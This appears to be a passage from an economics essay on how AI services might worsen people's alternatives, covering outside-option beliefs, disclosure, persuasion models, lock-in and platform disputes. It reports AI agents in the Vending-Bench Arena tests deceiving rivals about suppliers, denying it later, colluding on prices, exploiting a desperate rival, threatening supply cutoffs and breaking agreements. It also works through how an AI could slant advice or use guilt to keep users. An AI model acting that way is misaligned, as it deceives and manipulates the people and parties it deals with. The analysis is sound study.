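Large numbers don't always help the stronger party, however. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) studies one party who contracts with many others. If she can make each person's deal depend on what everyone else reports, she can threaten anyone who deviates with the harshest possible punishment. But Segal notes that this may not hold for large groups when there is some noise. That makes sense, because the stronger party can't respond to one refusal in a million by changing what all the others get if she can't detect it. An AI with accurate records of everyone's answers would have less of this problem.

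The AI also gains no power over a refuser by dealing with more people if the refuser's alternatives don't depend on those people. Many popular products, such as the navigation apps, don't make life worse for people who avoid them. Other people's acceptance can even help a refuser. If most families switched to an AI tutor, human tutors might have more free hours and charge less, at least until many of them left the profession.

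The AI must also value people's acceptance enough to give something up for it. In the farmers' example, if each farmer were worth only 7 to the company, it could not afford to sign anyone after the first one refused. A rival AI could also protect people by serving those the first had cut off, unless the two colluded, as some AI agents have done in tests described later.

People can use the same technology to organise. Someone could instruct an AI assistant to refuse an offer if at least a thousand of her neighbours also refuse, and to accept it otherwise. If her neighbours give similar instructions, nobody has to refuse first or risk refusing alone. The agreement would need to include only enough of the people whose choices affect hers, not everyone who uses the service. For many of the students, those people were mostly others at college. The students estimated that fellow students made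 up about 60 percent of their mutual friends on Instagram.

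## Control over what people know about their alternatives

People may accept an offer because they don't know they could do better by refusing it, alone or together. A stronger party that controls what they learn about their alternatives therefore has less need to make those alternatives worse. In the accounting above, the resulting loss is m, the amount by which someone underestimates what she would get by refusing.

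### Workers who judge other jobs by their own

Jäger, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options*, tested how well German employees know what they could earn elsewhere. In 2019, interviewers for a large household survey asked employees to imagine having to leave their job and find another in the same occupation within three months. They then asked whether the new job would pay more, less or the same, and by how much.

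The economists compared the answers with official employment records for people who had left the same firm in the past five years and had received unemployment benefits before starting their next job. Most had probably not left by choice, which made them a good match for the survey question.

Employees at firms where leavers gained 10 percent expected to gain only about 1 percentage point more from leaving than employees at firms where leavers gained nothing. If they had known their alternatives, the difference would have been 10 points. About 41 percent of employees expected exactly the same pay if they left. When asked how their pay compared with that of others in their occupation, 51 percent placed themselves between the 40th and 60th percentiles, though only 20 percent of employees belonged there.

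The main estimate comes from only 206 employees, but a different benchmark, which used a statistical model to predict each person's pay elsewhere, gave nearly the same answer. This result would have surprised other labor economists. *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (Jäger, Roth and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft, reports that these economists had predicted employees would expect about 7 points for every 10.

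The error is largest at low-paying firms, where people have the most to gain by leaving. At a firm about a quarter of the way up the pay ranking, employees underestimated their outside option by about 10 percentage points. Employees at high-paying firms were more accurate or, under the statistical model, even too optimistic.

In 2022, Jäger and colleagues showed about half of 2,468 full-time employees a chart of what similar workers earned. Someone who had underestimated that figure by 10 percent raised her estimate of her own outside option by about 5 points. The economists calculate that a 10-point increase in this estimate raises a person's stated chance of quitting by 2.6 points, from an average of about 23 percent. Correcting the error at the low-paying firms would therefore increase quits there by about 11 percent. The quitting figures are based on plans people reported in a survey,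 and the economists did not check who later quit.

The 2021 draft estimates that 10 to 17 percent of all jobs, and 21 to 35 percent of those in the lowest-paying fifth of firms, would not survive at current wages if workers had accurate beliefs. The published article leaves out this back-of-the-envelope calculation.

### How an employer gains from the error

Jäger and colleagues also model what happens when some workers judge the market by their own pay. Such a worker believes that the best wage available elsewhere is

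γ × (her current wage) + (1 − γ) × (the actual best wage)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her own wage. She looks for another job only if the gain she expects is greater than c, the cost of finding out what other firms pay. Her employer can therefore pay her up to c/(1 − γ) less than the best firm without losing her.

Suppose that finding out costs her the equivalent of €50 a month. If her beliefs are accurate, her employer can underpay her by €50. If γ is 0.9, he can underpay her by €500, because she thinks the gap between her pay and the best wage is a tenth of its real size. The formula also implies that he can make her alternatives look worse by cutting her pay. If he cuts it by €100, she lowers her estimate of the best wage by €90.

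Workers who know their alternatives can protect those who don't, because a firm that underpays everyone loses the informed ones. In the model's main numerical example, half of the workers are informed, and learning about their alternatives would cost the rest a tenth of the competitive wage. With these numbers, all firms pay the same wage as long as γ is below about 0.42. Above that, some firms do better by paying less and keeping only uninformed workers.

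But each firm in the model has to pay all its workers the same wage. An AI service that could tell which users were well informed could offer better terms only to them, and the well-informed users would then no longer protect the others.

The study doesn't show that employers cause the error, which could arise simply because people know their own pay best. An AI service might have more influence than an employer, since its users may also ask it what their alternatives are. Two well-known results in economics suggest that such influence has limits.

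### What a sceptical listener infers from silence

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a salesman who knows several facts about his product. He can withhold any of them but cannot lie, perhaps because the law forbids it. Milgrom found that the buyer assumes anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument. As Harbaugh and To (2005) explain, people have to disclose even bad news so that others don't suspect something worse.

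An AI that wants to keep a user does better when she thinks her alternatives are poor. Suppose her best alternative is equally likely to be worth 20, 40, 60 or 80 to her, and the AI knows the value and can prove it. If she assumed the average, 50, whenever the AI stayed silent, the AI would reveal a value of 20 or 40. Silence would then mean 60 or 80, an average of 70, so the AI would also do better to reveal a 60. It would stay silent only when the value was 80, and she can infer that value from its silence.

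This reasoning requires the user to know that the AI has something to reveal. Lecture notes from Duke University (2025) list this as an assumption, along with disclosure costing nothing. Milgrom says the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that the AI knows nothing about her best alternative. The AI can now stay silent when the value is 60 or 80 and appear uninformed. A user who understands this will estimate her alternative at about 57 when the AI is silent. If it is worth 80, she underestimates it by 23. Her errors average out because she tends to overestimate her alternative when the AI is uninformed, but she may still stay when she would gain the most by leaving.

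A user who has never heard of an alternative is in a worse position than one who knows it exists. If a rival service opened last month and her assistant doesn't mention it, she has no reason to notice the omission, let alone be suspicious of it. Her errors about her options may not cancel out, because she overlooks good alternatives but doesn't make up for it by imagining ones that don't exist.

Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman may report just the most favourable ones. An AI could similarly quote only the three worst of a rival's 50 customer reviews. A sceptical user would assume that the other 47 were at least as good as the best of those three. A user who took the three as typical would underrate the rival, even though the quotes were accurate.

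### Advice from a source with an interest

The other result allows for misleading messages. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who initially thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to generate evidence, and the judge knows which method he chose.

The same numbers apply to an AI service that has a 0.3 probability of being better for a user than its rival. To keep her, the AI tells her to stay whenever its service is better and in 3/7 of the cases where the rival is better. Otherwise it tells her to leave.

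| | AI says "stay" | AI says "leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Its service is better | 30% | 0% |
| The rival is better | 30% | 40% |

When she hears "stay", staying is right half the time, so she is just willing to do it. She stays in 60 percent of cases and chooses rightly in 70 percent of all cases (30 percent by staying and 40 percent by leaving). Without advice, she would always leave and would also be right 70 percent of the time. With full information, she would always be right.

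The AI's knowledge could have helped her a lot, but the AI gets all of the benefit, because it keeps her twice as often as it would if it told her everything. Its advice cannot leave her worse off on average than no advice would, because she could always ignore it. If it said "stay" in more than 3/7 of the cases where she would do better to leave, following it would more likely be wrong than right, so she would leave.

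### When advice does leave her worse off

That protection requires a listener who understands how the source produces its messages and responds rationally, which Kamenica (2019) describes as the standard assumption in this work. She must also start from accurate beliefs. Suppose she thinks the AI's service has a 40 percent chance of being better, when the true figure is still 30 percent. The AI can now say "stay" in two-thirds of the cases where the rival is better, and she will still follow its advice. She is then right only 53 percent of the time, whereas without advice she would have left and been right 70 percent of the time.

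She can also lose by being wrong about the rule. If she believes the AI follows the 3/7 rule but it says "stay" every time, she always stays and is right only 30 percent of the time. She might become suspicious if she asked often, but few people reconsider a service every day.

| Situation | She stays | She chooses rightly |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 30% | 100% |
| No advice | 0% | 70% |
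| Advice by a rule that she knows | 60% | 70% |
| Same, but she overestimates the AI's service | 77% | 53% |
| The AI secretly always says "stay" | 100% | 30% |

An adviser's cheating does less harm when the user knows how often it happens. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies a sender who can sometimes replace an official report with any message it likes, without the listener knowing when. Suppose the AI promises to be honest but has a 3/7 chance of overriding its promise and saying "stay" regardless. If the user knows this chance, she does exactly as well as under the 3/7 rule. If the chance is higher and she knows it, she ignores the AI. She loses only if she underestimates how often it cheats.

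Accurate beliefs are a strong assumption when she may not know what the possibilities are. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion, applies the model of the same name to persuasive AI and raises the objection that listing all possible states of the world is practically impossible in most cases. The silence argument has the same problem, since she can't assign a probability to a rival she has never thought of.

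Even a perfectly rational user can end up worse off if older sources of information disappear. Suppose a comparison website used to help her choose correctly 90 percent of the time, but closed when most people started asking the AI instead. With the AI's advice, she chooses correctly 70 percent of the time. This is no worse than having no advice, but worse than what she had before. Ignoring the AI won't bring the website back, just as one farmer could not keep the market going after the others had signed with the trading company.

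### Assistants that promote products

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether AI assistants can steer people who are choosing a product. It cites an estimate that 30 to 45 percent of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

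Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others talked to an assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version the assistant listed sponsored books first but wasn't told to promote them, while in the rest the researchers told it to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
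|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant lists sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant persuades and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most participants scored zero because only 22 percent noticed any bias when the assistant openly persuaded them, and 15 percent when it hid its intent. When participants did notice bias under open persuasion, 80 percent of the books they named were sponsored. They could work out what the assistant was promoting once they suspected bias, but the theory of disclosure assumes they will suspect it.

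Hiding the intent also made the assistants less persuasive, but even then they led people to choose sponsored books nearly twice as often as the search page did. The five models did not differ significantly.

The labels and the warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This is weaker evidence against disclosure as a remedy than it appears, because people who ignored a label weren't necessarily making a mistake. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who liked the sound of one had little reason to reject it. People would have more reason to pay attention to the label if a company promoted whatever earned it the most.

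For the same reason, the experiment measures how far assistants can steer people but not how much people lose by it. Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book, and between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, a share that did not differ significantly between versions. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the versions with persuasion and about 1 point with the search page. So a few people seem to have regretted their choice, but most who had kept their book still wanted it.

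Choosing a free e-book is also a small decision. Someone deciding whether to leave an AI service would have more at stake and more reason to check what the service told her, although she might well ask the same service to check it.

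## The cost of leaving, and lock-in on platforms

Someone who has used an AI service for years may have taught it her habits, moved her files into it and stopped practising the tasks it does for her. Her exit cost, s, is what she would lose by leaving. If the terms get worse, she will stay as long as she would lose more by leaving, even if she would never have joined on those terms.

The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". Before a deal, buyers and sellers can choose among many partners, but afterwards each depends on the one it picked. The participation constraint still applies after she has joined, with a lower floor:

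value of staying ≥ ū − s

### A discount first and a high price later

Companies may compete harder to attract a customer because they know she will be worth more to them once she has joined. Farrell and Klemperer describe this competition in their 2007 survey of research on lock-in.

Suppose a service costs any company 50 a year to provide, leaving a provider costs the customer 30, and companies can't commit to next year's price. In the second year, a rival would charge her 50, but switching would cost her another 30, so her current provider can charge up to 80 and make a profit of 30. In the first year, companies compete for that future profit by undercutting each other until the price falls to 20. She pays 100 over the two years, the same as if leaving were free.

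If the service costs c a year to provide and switching companies costs the customer s, she pays c − s in the first year and c + s in the second, so s cancels out. This holds even if she doesn't foresee the second price, as long as the companies do and are equally good at exploiting it, because they then compete for her by cutting the first price by s.

Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. It does no harm in the simplest model, but they warn that the outcome is usually worse, and think exit costs are more likely to raise overall prices than to lower them.

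### When the discount is too small

The table extends the example to other cases. In each one, the service is worth 100 a year to the customer, and leaving costs her the same whether she moves to a rival or goes without the service.

| Situation | First year | Second year | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, leaving is free | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Competition, leaving costs 30 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
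| Competition, exit cost unexpectedly rises to 50 after she joins | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Single supplier, leaving is free | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Single supplier, leaving costs 30 and she foresees the price rise | 70 | 130 | 200 |
| Single supplier, leaving costs 30 and she doesn't foresee it | 100 | 130 | 230 |

A single supplier has no rivals to outbid, so the customer gets the 30 back only if she insists on it. If she foresees a price of 130 in the second year, she will refuse to pay more than 70 in the first. If she doesn't, she pays 230 over the two years for something worth 200 and would have been better off without it. Competing suppliers would have given her the 30 back even if she hadn't foreseen the second-year price.

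The third row shows what happens if the exit cost rises from 30 to 50 after she joins. The companies based their discount on an exit cost of 30, so nobody compensates her for the other 20. If they had all expected 50, they would have offered her the first year free. This exception could matter a great deal for AI, because companies that compete for users today may not know what later versions of their systems will be able to do to keep those users, and they can't offer discounts based on profits they don't expect.

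The discount can also be too small when the service is cheap to provide. If the service costs 20 a year to provide and leaving costs 30, competition would push the first price to −10. Companies are reluctant to pay people to join, for the reasons given earlier, and many AI services are already free at the start. Companies may spend the money on advertising instead, which leaves neither them nor their customers better off.

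A company can also take advantage of a captive customer by letting its service get worse instead of raising its price. Quality is often harder to specify in a contract than price, so a guaranteed price may protect the customer less than it seems to.

A company's need to attract new customers gives existing ones some protection if it has to charge everyone the same price. A company with few locked-in customers and many still to win will keep its price low, whereas one that already has most of the market gains more by raising it. An AI service that set a separate price for each user could attract new users without offering existing ones the same terms.

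Exit costs can be large even for simple products. Shum estimated in 1999 that households switching breakfast cereal brands behaved as if the switch cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Kim and colleagues put the cost of changing banks in Norway at about 4 percent of the customer's loan. Both estimates are rough because they assume that people ignore how today's choice will affect them later.

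### Do people avoid deals that could trap them?

Customers might protect themselves by avoiding relationships in which the other side could later take advantage of them. Engel and Helland (2024), in *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, ran an experiment measuring how willing people were to enter such relationships. The experiment did not include any bargaining afterwards.

Each of 200 participants in Bonn, mostly students, could enter a deal that paid 100 units with a probability of 80 percent and 10 units otherwise. The instructions told them that the deal was worth 82 units on average if they always lost the other 90 when the deal did not pay 100. Each participant named the lowest price at which she would give up the deal. A computer then drew a random price, and she received it instead of the deal if it was higher than hers. Naming a low price therefore meant that she was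 keen to avoid the risk.

Every participant first faced a version that depended only on chance, then one of four other versions in which another participant could end up with the lost money.

| Version | Who gets the 90 units she loses | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | The experimenters | 77.4 |
| Windfall | Another participant, automatically | 80.4 |
| Exploitation | Another participant, who can choose whether to take it | 75.3 |
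| Bilateral | A partner who can take it, and from whom she might be able to take money too | 73.9 |
| Exchange | A partner who can take it, after both have agreed to the deal | 76.5 |

People minded more when a partner could choose to take their money than when the loss depended only on chance. Yet the partner's choice made the deal no worse on average, and might have made it better, because some partners would leave the money alone. People did not mind another person gaining, and even seem to have preferred it to the money going back to the experimenters. When both partners had agreed to the deal, the average price was about the same as in the chance version. Engel and Helland suggest that some participants trusted a partner who had taken the same risk.

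The researchers repeated the experiment online with people aged 30 or over who had experience of negotiating. These participants accepted less risk overall. More than a third of those in the exchange version were more cautious than they had been when only chance was involved, compared with about a quarter of the students.

So some people avoid deals that leave them open to exploitation, but the average effect was only a few units out of 82. The participants also knew their exact chance of losing and how much they would lose, whereas someone who signs up for an AI service gets no such figures and may not think of the risk at all.

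Victims in the experiment also had no way to respond. Engel and Helland cite earlier work in which people who had been taken advantage of often retaliated, even when doing so left them worse off, and their partners partly anticipated this. A user who cannot affect anything that matters to an AI would lack this protection.

### What cancellation terms reveal

A company can reassure customers by making it cheap to leave. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2009) models a seller who knows more than the buyer about whether a service will suit her. The seller advises her whether to sign up. She learns what the service is worth to her by using it, and can then cancel for a refund.

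Suppose the service costs 10 to set up and another 40 to continue, and the buyer pays 60 in advance. The seller makes 10 if she keeps the service. If she cancels, he saves the 40 but has to pay the refund. When the chance that she will cancel is x, his expected profit from signing her up is

10 + x(40 − refund)

With a refund of 40, he makes 10 whatever happens, so he recommends the service to everyone and she learns nothing from his advice. With a full refund of 60, he loses 10 whenever someone cancels, so he recommends the service only to people who are at least as likely to keep it as to cancel, which makes his advice useful. With a refund of 20, he makes 30 from each person who cancels, so he would rather sign up people the service doesn't suit.

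Wary buyers understand this, so a seller who wants their business offers a generous refund. Inderst and Ottaviani find that a law requiring a larger refund would not help these buyers, because the seller would raise the price and too many people would cancel.

Credulous buyers believe whatever the seller tells them. Suppose he assures a buyer the service will be worth 100 to her, and she agrees to pay 100. In fact there is a 50 percent chance it will be worth only 10, in which case she will cancel and get back 20. On average she receives 60 for her 100, a loss of 40. If the law required him to refund at least the 40 he saves when she cancels, her average loss would fall to 30. He couldn't raise the price to make up for it, because she is sure she won't cancel and so places no value on the refund.

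Inderst and Ottaviani find that when some buyers are credulous and others are not, a regulator can safely impose a minimum refund no greater than the seller's savings. The minimum doesn't affect sellers who already offer more, and it makes targeting only credulous buyers less profitable.

Stronger competition helps wary buyers in this model, but it can hurt credulous ones. Suppose competition pushes the price down to 45 while the refund stays at 20. The seller now loses 5 on each customer who keeps the service and makes 15 on each one who cancels. He therefore gains by recommending the service to anyone with more than a 25 percent chance of cancelling, and by turning away the people it would suit best.

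The buyer in the model learns what the service is worth by using it, and nobody tries to talk her out of cancelling. Unlike this seller, an AI service could keep advising her after she joined, including on whether to leave. A refund would also return only her money, not the time she spent teaching the AI her preferences or a skill she has lost.

### What a user of AI would lose by leaving

Engel and Helland note that sharing sensitive information can tie people to a partner. After a few years, an AI assistant may know about a user's health, work and family. If a new assistant would need three months to learn as much, and its mistakes would cost her 10 a month until then, her exit cost is 30. Data portability rules aim to let her take her records in a form the new assistant can use, which could avoid much of this cost. But the old provider can keep what she told it unless it agrees to delete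 the information or the law requires it to.

Connections to other systems also make leaving harder. Greenstein studied how US federal agencies bought mainframe computers in the 1970s and found that they tended to stay with their existing supplier, even after he allowed for other differences. An agency that switched might have had to replace programs and retrain staff as well as buy a new machine. A company that lets an AI handle its payments, stock and customer messages could be in a similar position. It might add each connection separately for convenience, and only later notice how hard it would be to undo all of them.

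A company can also deliberately make one of its products depend on another. Engel and Helland give the example of cheap copying machines that need the maker's own expensive toner. An AI company could similarly offer a free assistant that works well only with the company's own email, calendar and storage.

Lost skill differs from the other exit costs because it mainly affects people who want to do without AI altogether. Suppose a translator can earn 160 a day unaided and 200 with an AI, so she will pay up to 40 a day to use it. After several years she is out of practice and could earn only 120 without it. She will now pay up to 80 a day, although the AI is no better than before.

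A competing AI could still protect her. If it offered the same help for 20 a day, her present provider could charge no more than 20 plus the cost of moving. Her lost skill would not leave her worse off while she kept using AI, but it would hurt her if the rival closed, raised its price or began to cooperate with her provider. Someone who trusts none of the available AIs lacks this protection and is harmed immediately, because the only alternative she accepts, working without AI, has become worse.

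Practice could preserve or restore some of a translator's skill. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a person who has learned to use two products can move between them without learning either again. Similarly, a translator who worked without the AI one day a week would keep her unaided earnings as a real alternative. She would give up 40 in income on that day, less whatever she saved on the AI, and she might not think it worthwhile until the terms got worse. A skill that most of a profession had lost would be harder to recover, because few people would be left to teach it.

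How much skill people lose probably varies with the task and with how they use the AI. Someone who asks it to explain its corrections may improve. A company can profit from the loss of skill without having tried to cause it.

Emotional attachment is harder to assess, because it can be a good reason to stay. If a lonely man enjoys talking to an AI companion, his enjoyment is part of the relationship's value and shouldn't count as an exit cost. But he might also stay because he would feel guilty about abandoning it. The guilt is an exit cost, because it keeps him there without making his time with the companion any better. Farrell and Klemperer's survey includes psychological costs of this kind and cites research showing that people come to like a product more because they have chosen it.

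A companion app could increase a user's guilt just when he tries to leave. If he says goodbye and it replies that it will be lonely without him, staying a little longer may feel easier than going. The reply costs the company almost nothing, and he had no way to take it into account when he joined. But it could backfire by annoying him or showing him that the app was trying to keep him. A company that cares only about how long people use the app today might still allow such replies if annoyed users didn't leave until months later.

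### Amazon and sellers' prices on other sites

Because platforms control access to customers, they can make leaving costly even for sellers who feel no attachment and have lost no skills. A shop that sells through Amazon can also sell through its own website, but it may depend on Amazon for most of its sales. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, is suing Amazon over policies on the prices sellers charge elsewhere. According to Koenig's *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial* (2026), the FTC alleges that Amazon created an artificial price floor for online retail.

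To see how such a floor could work, suppose a seller wants to receive 70 for a lamp. A large platform charges her 30 per sale, so she lists the lamp there for 100. A smaller rival charges 10, so she lists it there for 80. If the large platform hides the listings of anyone who charges less elsewhere, she will probably raise her price on the rival site to 100. Shoppers then have no reason to go there, and the rival can't attract them by keeping its fees low.

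The seller's dependence on the large platform is an exit cost, which lets the policy make her alternatives worse. She can use the rival site, but she sells less there than she would at a price of 80. Shoppers also lose a cheaper option, including those who have never bought from the large platform.

The FTC and Amazon still dispute whether Amazon's policies had this effect. At a December 2026 hearing, their economists disagreed about what the policies did (Riley, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*, 2026). In October, Amazon had asked the judge to drop the claims about its delivery business and its Project Nessie pricing algorithm (Riley, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*, 2026).

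The judge has refused to postpone the federal trial, although it may overlap with a case that California's attorney general has brought against Amazon. The federal trial is due to start in Seattle on March 29, 2027 (Rhodes, 2026, *Price Fixing*), and a judge will decide it without a jury. The price floor is still an allegation, and the court has not ruled on whether Amazon broke the law.

### WhatsApp and rival chatbots

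In the WhatsApp dispute, a platform changed its terms after other companies had come to rely on them. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, offers a service that lets businesses exchange messages with their customers. Providers of general-purpose chatbots, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, also used this service to reach people inside the app. According to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Board Imposes Interim Measures On Meta Over WhatsApp Access Restrictions*, Turkey's competition authority noted that Meta had encouraged such uses and had given some AI providers technical support.

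On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude companies whose main product on WhatsApp was AI. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from January 15, 2026 to existing ones. A shop could still use AI to answer its customers' questions. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained in the app, and the Turkish authority observed that users could not remove its icon.

WhatsApp's new terms forced out chatbot providers that had built an audience there, and leaving meant losing some of that audience. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that under EU competition rules, a dominant company that refuses access to a newcomer generally breaks the law only if competitors cannot do without that access. Regulators can object more easily when a company withdraws access it had already granted.

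The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. In March, Meta let rival AI chatbots back onto WhatsApp for a fee, but on June 9 the Commission ordered it to restore free access while the investigation continued. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). If she is right, the fee kept rivals out almost as effectively as the ban had.

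Meta said it would appeal. It called the order an overreach that gave OpenAI and other very large companies free use of a product that many European businesses pay for. In February, it had argued that people can reach chatbots through app stores, websites and their devices, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*.

That last argument has some merit. A WhatsApp user who dislikes Meta AI can open another chatbot in a separate app, so the ban did her little harm at first. It did more harm to the providers, particularly small ones without a well-known app of their own. Ribera was concerned that companies might have to leave the market before an ordinary investigation ended. If enough of them did, users' alternatives to Meta AI would get worse, and a later ruling might not bring those companies back.

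The European Commission has not made a final finding that Meta broke the law. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the conduct as infringing competition rules "at first sight", which is enough for a temporary order if there is a risk of serious and irreparable harm. The order lasts until the Commission decides the case, or until June 2029 at the latest. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission has since published its full reasoning, which rejects Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban, and that the fee restored real access.

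Turkey's competition authority has also issued a temporary order and opened a full investigation. It found strong indications that Meta had abused a dominant position, but this too is not a final decision. ChatGPT has already returned to WhatsApp as a result of the European order, as t3n's *ChatGPT zurück auf Whatsapp* (2026) reports.

### How an AI could go further than a platform

Meta put its ban in its published terms, where rivals and regulators could read it. An AI could make leaving harder without any written rule. It might save a user's work in a form that other systems handle badly, or do a task for her when she had asked how to do it herself. Each choice could have an innocent explanation and could vary between users, so an investigator would need to compare many users to find a pattern. The company running the AI might not know about the pattern either.

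A platform's influence also depends heavily on what people can't get elsewhere. Any influence Amazon has over prices on rival sites comes from sellers' need to reach its customers, since it doesn't run those sites. An AI that managed a seller's listings on every site could set all those prices itself. It would need her permission, which she could in principle withdraw, but by then she might have nobody else who knew how to run her shop.

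Platforms still need their users, which limits how badly they can treat them. Amazon would have little to offer shoppers if its sellers all left, and WhatsApp is of little use to someone whose friends have all moved to another app. Today's AI companies also need their users' money and often their data. These needs protect users as a group much more than any one user.

In Williamson's account, both sides come to depend on each other, so each has bargaining power. But a service with a hundred million users loses very little when one leaves, however much that person depends on it. An advanced AI that could earn its own income might not need any users at all.

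## What AI systems have done to other parties' alternatives in tests

Much of the evidence on how AI systems treat parties that depend on them comes from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business that Andon Labs created to test AI agents. Some models treated their rivals the way the employers and platforms in earlier sections treated workers and sellers. Others did this much less and still made money.

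### Competing vending machines

In the solo version, Vending-Bench 2, an AI starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries never arrive. The research organisation Epoch AI says the published score is an average of five runs. The Japanese technology news site TechFeed reports that each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

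In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, so one model can become another's supplier.

Andon Labs told each agent to maximize its profits relative to its competitors' and warned that after a year only the most profitable agents would continue and the others would be shut down. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published these instructions in its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

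In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer pays for coercion and recovers the cost only through lower wages. Andon Labs' Arena scores agents against their rivals, so an agent gains from anything that hurts a rival, even if it never gets a better deal from that rival. Few real companies are in that position, so the Arena probably gives its agents an unusually strong motive to attack each other's alternatives.

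### Hidden suppliers and an empty machine

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, competed in a simulation against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. Inc. magazine reports that Opus 4.6 misled its rivals into using more expensive suppliers and kept its own cheaper suppliers secret. Futurism reports that it denied doing so several simulated months later.

Suppose a crate of drinks costs $20 from Opus 4.6's own supplier and $30 from the one it recommends to a rival. A rival that trusts the recommendation thinks $30 is the best price available. If Opus 4.6 offered it a crate for $28, the rival would accept and pay $8 more than it needed to. This is m in the accounting above, because the $20 supplier is still available but the rival doesn't know about it.

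When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at mark-ups of 22 to 75 percent, according to the website Claude World. Suppose Opus 4.6 bought a snack for $1 and sold it to GPT-5.2 for $1.75, and GPT-5.2 could resell it for $2.50. GPT-5.2 would be better off paying the mark-up than leaving its machine empty. If Opus 4.6 did not contribute to the shortage, then by Zimmerman's test Opus 4.6 exploited GPT-5.2 but did not coerce it.

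Opus 4.6 also persuaded all three rivals to fix prices, at $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. This time the customers lost alternatives. Someone who thinks $3 is too much for water can normally try the next machine, but under a cartel she finds the same price there. The collusion lowers her payoff from refusing, as wage-fixing by mine owners did for miners.

These details come from press accounts of Andon Labs' findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 confirms the outline, reporting that Andon Labs saw the model collude on prices, deceive other players and take advantage of a desperate one.

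### Making a rival dependent

When an earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview played against Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the other models did this, according to Anthropic.

Such a threat could make a rival accept less than it would have earned without the AI. Suppose a rival earns $100 a week when it buys its own stock and $110 when it buys from the AI, so it accepts the AI's offer and stops dealing with its old suppliers. If the AI cut it off, its machine would be empty for two weeks while it arranged new deliveries. With ten weeks left in the year, it would then earn $800, from eight weeks at $100. So it will obey any demand that leaves it with at least $80 a week, although it would have earned $100 a week without the deal.

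The rival's exit cost in this example is $200. The AI does not have to interfere with the old suppliers, because returning to them takes time. Like Basu's landlord, it uses only its freedom not to trade. Its threat is also more believable than the landlord's, because a cutoff would cost it some wholesale profit, but an empty machine next door would improve its ranking.

This is the clearest case in the Arena of a model worsening what a rival could get by refusing, but it comes from a version that Anthropic later replaced. Anthropic says it could not give Andon Labs the final version to test. In internal tests, the final version scored somewhat better than the earlier one on traits related to prosocial behaviour, and Anthropic expected at least a modest improvement in the Arena too.

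Another model later came up with a similar plan. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a single instance, in which Claude Fable 5 saw a chance to profit from a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Fable 5 lost to both opponents in the Arena, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whatever came of the plan.

According to TechFeed, agents in a round on July 24, 2026, made deals that included bulk discounts tied to retail prices. Such a discount gives the supplier some influence over its rival's prices. But a rival that declines can still buy elsewhere on the old terms, so the discount is an offer, at least until the rival loses contact with its other suppliers.

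### Truces and price wars

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew that their competitors were AIs, but not which model ran which machine, because the models had human pseudonyms. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, and the other two models broke three between them. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

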